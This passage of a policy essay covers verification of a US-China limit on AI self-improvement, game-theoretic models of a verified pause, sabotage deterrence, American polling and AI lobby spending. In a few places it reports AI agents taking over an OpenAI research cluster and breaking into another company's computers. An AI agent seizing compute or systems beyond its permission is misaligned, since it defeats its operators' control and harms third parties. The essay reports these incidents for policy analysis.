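The New Indian Express objects that, from outside, a data centre training its own successor looks exactly like one that answers questions about recipes. This slightly overstates the problem, because thousands of chips work in step during a large pre-training run, which can make the building's power use rise and fall sharply. But operators already try to smooth these swings because they strain the grid. Reinforcement learning is even harder to recognise, since much of it consists of models producing answers, just as they do for customers.

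The speed of self-improvement depends on new ideas as well as computing power. A new idea might make training twice as efficient after a few small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses this problem under a proposed treaty restricting both chips and research. The treaty might also have to ban research that would undermine inspections, such as ways to train one model across many scattered sites. Inspectors would probably need to interview researchers and read records of experiments, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

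METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace shows that outsiders can roughly measure a company's pace when it cooperates. But it would be much harder to give Chinese inspectors the same access to Anthropic, or American inspectors similar access to DeepSeek.

Negotiators could instead limit something easier to check than the rate of progress. To enforce a waiting period like the one Amodei wants for American companies, inspectors would have to confirm two dates, though they would still have to know that a new model existed. A cap on the chips each developer uses for research is another option, but Amodei concedes that developers might find ways around limits on inputs.

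Most of the verification tools are still at the research stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for many more teams to build and test complete systems, each designed to check a particular claim. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly. Joint preparation would not commit either side to a slowdown, and it would show fairly quickly whether they could agree even on the technical work.

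### What the test ban and SALT left out

The nuclear powers began by banning the tests that other countries could detect from a distance. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 5 August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed tests underground because small explosions there were hard to tell from earthquakes and the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, while the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

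Both countries kept testing underground for decades, so the treaty did little to slow the development of new weapons. But it greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public most. A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons could similarly remove one serious danger while the race continued.

The technology for checking nuclear tests improved partly because governments paid for it. America's Project Vela, which began in 1959, developed satellites and seismic methods for detecting nuclear explosions. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, but doubts about measurement helped to delay the treaty's entry into force until 1990. In 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. Amodo offers both projects as models for AI. The second is less encouraging if AI agreements need to be checked soon,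 because it took place 14 years after the agreement it helped to bring into force.

Amodei takes SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, as his model for a speed limit on AI self-improvement. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Satellite images showed silos and submarines but not how many warheads each missile carried. The United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on their missiles, and their arsenals kept growing under the freeze.

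SALT II, signed in 1979, made verification easier with a counting rule. If a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. An AI treaty could similarly treat every data centre above a certain size as if it were training a frontier model, whatever its owner said. Inspectors would then need to see much less inside the building. But the treaty would also limit many data centres that only serve customers, which neither country's companies would accept easily.

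### How long a verified pause could last

Gan models when two countries would keep to a joint pause. In the model, the leader starts six months ahead. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because its progress would slow. The leader's ideas initially account for 81% of that progress, but the follower would gain less from them as the gap closed and have to rely on its own slower research.

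If both countries pause, the gap in capability stays the same. But they keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that started cheating after two years would need only 5.7 months to catch up, so the leader would have to discover the cheating and respond within that time. Gan calls this shrinking period the agreement's "clock".

The payoffs in Gan's main example are invented. Each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause and 1 from a race. If one country cheats and the other does not respond in time, the cheat gets 3.2. If the other catches it in time, both go back to racing and the cheat gets 1. Let q be the chance of catching a cheat in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

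q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2 is no more than 2.5.

So q must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. When there is less time to respond, inspectors must look harder to reach this figure. Each country pays for the inspections, and it will pay no more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Does the agreement hold? |
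|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, whereas Plan A's pause is meant to last five years. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last at least 31.8 months, but if it cost twice as much, neither country would agree at all. If a country needed two months to restart its own programme after catching the other cheating, it could sustain the agreement for only 10.9 months. If both countries also carried out the same safety research and could verify it, the agreement would last 25.5 months, because cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more.

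Growing computing power drives the clock, so a treaty that also froze each country's stock of chips would largely stop it. Gan does not model such a freeze. It would be expensive for companies that need chips to serve customers, but it would rely on counting chips, which are what inspectors can count best.

An agreement is harder to police when the countries are evenly matched. A country six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for the agreement to work at the standard monitoring cost. Chip controls might therefore help verification by slowing a potential cheater, even if they make China less willing to negotiate.

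Even where the agreement holds, a 32% chance of detection gives a government that cheats a 68% chance of success. That chance of detection deters a government that weighs gains and losses as the model assumes, but it would not reassure many generals. Under Gan's formula, reducing the chance of successful cheating to 10% at the start of the pause would require monitoring that costs about 5.2, more than three times what either country would pay.

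The results also depend on how dangerous a race is. In the main example, governments believe it carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. Gan's simulations of the same scenario put the chance at 80%. At 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first prefer to stay paused, so its threat to restart the race would not be believable. The agreement would work only between 6.1 and 10.4 months into the pause, after some safety research had made racing less dangerous and before the follower could catch up too quickly.

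A joint pause could greatly reduce the danger if it held. In the simulations, pausing for 24 months while continuing safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, assuming that the danger ends as soon as one country finishes developing top-level AI. If each country instead remains dangerous until it has finished, the chance is 79%.

The model assumes that overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. In the standard scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart and still reach the final level first. If only finishing first mattered, this follower would have no reason to cheat. Gan leaves out false alarms and repeated negotiation. The dates are therefore best used to compare treaty terms, not to forecast how long a treaty would last.

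### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of restraint that needs no treaty. They expect that if a country saw a rival close to dominating the world through AI, it would sabotage the rival's project. It might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. If each side knows the other can do this, neither has much to gain from racing to superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

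Threatening sabotage is attractive because it relies on self-interest instead of trust. It might also fix the weakness in Gan's model, where a frightened leader won't punish a cheat by restarting the race. Sabotage would punish the cheat without making the leader's own AI any more dangerous.

But a country has to know when to attack. Under nuclear deterrence, the trigger is a missile launch, which radar and satellites can detect within minutes. For sabotage, it would be a judgement about how capable a rival's software is becoming. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Sabotage therefore requires much of the same information as a treaty, and a false alarm is more dangerous because it could start a war rather than an argument over an inspector's findings.

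Sabotage may also only delay a rival's work. The Stuxnet computer worm, which American and Israeli agencies are widely believed to have built, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and expanded its programme. An AI developer can keep copies of a model's weights in several places, and bombing would not erase what its researchers know. Fear of attack would also encourage both countries to scatter or bury their data centres, which would make a later treaty harder to verify.

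The victim also would not always know what had happened. In July, OpenAI's own agents took over one of its research clusters without foreign involvement. A Chinese company in that position might reasonably suspect American sabotage, and vice versa. Governments that relied on threats of sabotage would need a working incident channel even more than governments that had signed a treaty.

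## Public opinion and the influence of petitions

If a president agreed to limits on AI, by treaty or by law, most American voters would support the general idea. Large majorities say in polls that they want slower AI development and stricter rules, even if China might pull ahead. But polls found similar majorities in 2023, and Congress has still passed no law on frontier safety, so public support evidently isn't enough to get one passed.

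### What Americans want

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. To allow time to judge whether powerful systems are safe, 47% wanted to slow development and 30% wanted to pause it. Another 14% would keep the present pace and 5% would speed up, as the Egyptian news site El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults the same month, also found that people would rather slow AI than stop it. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% thought AI was developing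 too fast and 8% too slowly.

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that respondents preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%. But they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Many people who say yes to a pause are therefore rejecting the status quo and would accept a less strict policy.

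Both organisations want stricter rules, and the AI Policy Institute recruited its sample from online panels that anyone can join. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) got a similar result from a panel designed to represent all adults. Of the 1,320 people it surveyed in June and July, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8% thought it had done too much. Among Republicans, 58% thought it had done too little.

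Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, found that 80% would let the federal government block the release of a risky system. Legislators have usually taken this kind of power out of their bills.

Voters are less sure who should regulate. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, commissioned a poll in June 2025 in which most voters preferred a national framework to state rules, according to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025). The AI Policy Institute found that only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let them do so until Congress acts. The two results are compatible because people would like Congress to set the rules but want to keep state laws until it does.

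### When pollsters mention China

Most Americans also consider US leadership in AI important. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 people rated its importance at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 43% thought it extremely or very important and another 34% somewhat important.

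People can want both AI safety and a lead in AI development, so several pollsters have made them choose. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, offered a choice between oversight and speed without naming China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* named China in the option for speed. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported a survey by the polling firm Change Research that presented losing the lead to China as a possible consequence of stricter rules.

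| Poll | Choice | Names China? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress, 2,000 adults, 2025 | More government oversight even if progress is slower, or faster progress even with less oversight | No | 54% to 23% for oversight |
| AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | No | 78% to 8% for standards |
| Fox News, 1,001 voters, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | Yes | About 80% to 20% for care |
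| Swartz, 2,702 voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead, or not | Yes | A majority for stricter rules |

Most people still favor caution when a poll question mentions China. Support for caution in the Fox News poll was higher than support for oversight in the Demand Progress poll, even when the 23% of Demand Progress respondents who were unsure are excluded, which raises support for oversight to 70%. This is probably because a "careful approach" seems to have no downside, while "government oversight" puts off people who distrust the government.

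These polls differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of mentioning China. A pollster would have to ask two random halves of one sample the same question, mentioning China to only one half, and no recent published survey seems to have done so. In the closest experiment, from 2018, researchers gave random groups of Americans different arguments about an AI arms race with China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* concluded that people who warn of the dangers of such a race need to explain the trade-offs, since many respondents saw no conflict between investing more in military AI and cooperating with China.

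The Pew survey also found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, though nearly every published estimate puts American developers months ahead. If so many people think their country is already behind and most still want to slow down, fear of losing the lead can't be decisive for them.

A sceptic could object that few of them have thought about what losing would mean. The University of Maryland partly addressed this in the summer of 2025 by giving 1,202 adults arguments on both sides. RCR Wireless reports that between 59% and 69% agreed with arguments against regulation, such as the risk of stifling innovation, while 77% to 84% agreed with arguments for preventing harm in advance. Government certification of AI systems had 79% support, though it is a much milder measure than a slowdown.

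People in other countries want regulation too. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries on how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that "AI requires regulation". Agreement was strongest in China, Britain and the United States, slightly weaker in Germany and Brazil, and weakest in South Africa and India, though still considerable there. The public therefore accepts the principle in both China and the United States, the two countries said to be racing. The statement is easy to agree with, however, because it mentions no drawbacks, and people in China may have been thinking of rules on content rather than loss of control.

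### Whether AI decides votes

Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Just before the November elections, however, HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) noted that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that would decide their vote. In exit polls, 56% then called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

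These findings conflict less than they seem to. People readily call an issue important when a pollster asks about it alone, but they rank it lower when comparing it with the cost of living. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of noise and electricity use. Between early spring and early summer, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in the Annenberg surveys, while the share who wanted more regulation of AI hardly changed. Some of AI's new influence in elections therefore has little to do with frontier models, and a politician could satisfy voters who oppose data centres by blocking their construction.

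### The money on each side

Two networks of political committees fought over AI regulation in 2026, and people who profit from AI funded much of both. Leading the Future wants light federal rules to replace state laws, while Public First wants stricter oversight. The fundraising figures below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the spending figures and election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

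| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats, some with hardly any record on AI. Its best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier AI, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. The network spent $8 million against Bores, who blamed AI "oligarchs" for the result. But Public First spent $15 million on his side, so the industry's money can't fully explain his loss.

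In November, Leading the Future lost most of its riskier bets. Its Republican arm and an allied committee spent $4.8 million backing Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. She lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI law, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's, but several Republicans it supported lost. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that wants stricter rules, spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates, both of whom lost.

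These results are a poor test of either side's advertising, because Democrats did well across the country and the networks mostly didn't campaign hard in the autumn. According to an analysis by The Intercept, relayed by HR NEWS, the networks put $50.7 million into the primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas and Ohio who won by campaigning on unease about data centres.

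Money like this can also make legislators afraid to sponsor a bill. The threat is less convincing now that Wiener and Rutinel are going to Congress, though Bores's defeat may still worry some legislators.

### What followed the petitions

No developer paused in response to the 2023 letter, but its request for capable public institutions had more success. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Roussel and colleagues recount that by May 2024 a group of governments had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

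The letter was only partly responsible. Ministers had just seen from GPT-4 what the technology could do, and company heads could speak to them in private. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared. Eight days after the statement, he announced the summit that produced the declaration.

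The petitions did not create the public majority for caution either. In the summer of 2023, 72% of American voters already wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Three years later, Quinnipiac used different wording and found similar figures, with 77% for slowing or pausing and 5% for speeding up.

Federal policy moved in the opposite direction from the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Seven weeks after the statement, Trump signed his order against state AI laws. The bill by Sanders and Casar to outlaw superintelligence shares the statement's aim, but Congress has not passed it.

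The effect of "Pacing the Frontier" is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face break-in, because the employees published the petition a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. The petition cannot have prompted the FRONTIER Act, which sponsors had introduced five days earlier. Amodei's September essay echoed the petition's title, but he gave the break-in and recursive self-improvement as his reasons. The legislation most likely to show the petition's influence is Trahan's November outline, which reportedly adds disclosures about AI systems that build their successors, a subject both the employees and Amodei had raised by then.

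Specific events produced much faster responses. The White House began planning to vet new models within about a month of the Mythos disclosure, and in June it took Anthropic's models off the market over a reported weakness in their safeguards. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI after the break-in, and quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

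Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which the most persuasive case for guardrails began with familiar worries such as jobs, moved on to the break-in, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to measure public opinion, but the result suggests that incidents make a petition's warnings easier to believe.

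Petitions can put a subject on the agenda, but their signatories are seldom present when officials settle the text, and private lobbying has had more effect on the details. David Sacks persuaded Trump to weaken the June executive order before he signed it, and OpenAI lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI rules in 2023 while publicly asking for regulation, Vox reports. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the researcher Samm Sacks describes an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

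The executives who called for a slowdown in September 2026 gained access to policymakers but achieved little. ABC News reported that Trump led the opposition, Vice President Vance was cautious and the House speaker deferred to the White House, while Democrats held briefings. The companies signed a voluntary accord seventeen days after Amodei's essay. Eleven weeks after the essay, VandeHei and Allen wrote that there were "no new laws, no real enforcement".

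Congress rarely passes a major law in eleven weeks, especially around an election, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the appeal failed for good. But Congress and the White House did not treat the executives' warning as an emergency like the 2008 financial crisis or the 2020 pandemic, when they acted quickly.

### How far to trust the people who build it

AI developers' warnings deserve extra weight on some subjects because their staff have seen unreleased models and internal tests that nobody else has. Admissions that hurt the company are also more credible. A company that admits its AI agents broke into someone else's computers invites criticism and gives customers a reason to leave. But working on a model gives nobody special knowledge of how China would respond to a slowdown or which agency should regulate AI.

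The public agrees with the warnings but does not trust the people who give them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, El Balad reports. Their suspicion is reasonable, since both alarm and regulation can be good for business, and it is a good reason to check what the companies say. Outsiders have been able to check some of it. Programmers patched the flaws that Mythos found, and METR read the agents' messages. Some warnings also come from people with nothing to sell. In a Pew survey that RCR Wireless describes, 56% of AI experts worried more that the government would regulate too little than too much.

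Commercial interest also affects the people who say that slowing down is too risky. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies, and Altman himself made the argument in 2023, when he told The Atlantic that people in democracies should prefer OpenAI's success to that of authoritarian governments. A financial stake is therefore no more reason to dismiss warnings about AI than to dismiss reassurances about it.

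The political spending of the companies and their leaders is better evidence of what they want than their public statements. Anthropic gave $40 million to a group that supports the oversight it asks for, so its spending matches its stated position, though it still has a stake in the outcome. Brockman signed the White House accord and, with Altman, called in November for limits on how capable AI may become. Yet he and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes strict rules. In September he backed out of giving another $25 million, perhaps because he had changed his mind, or perhaps because the network had become unpopular.
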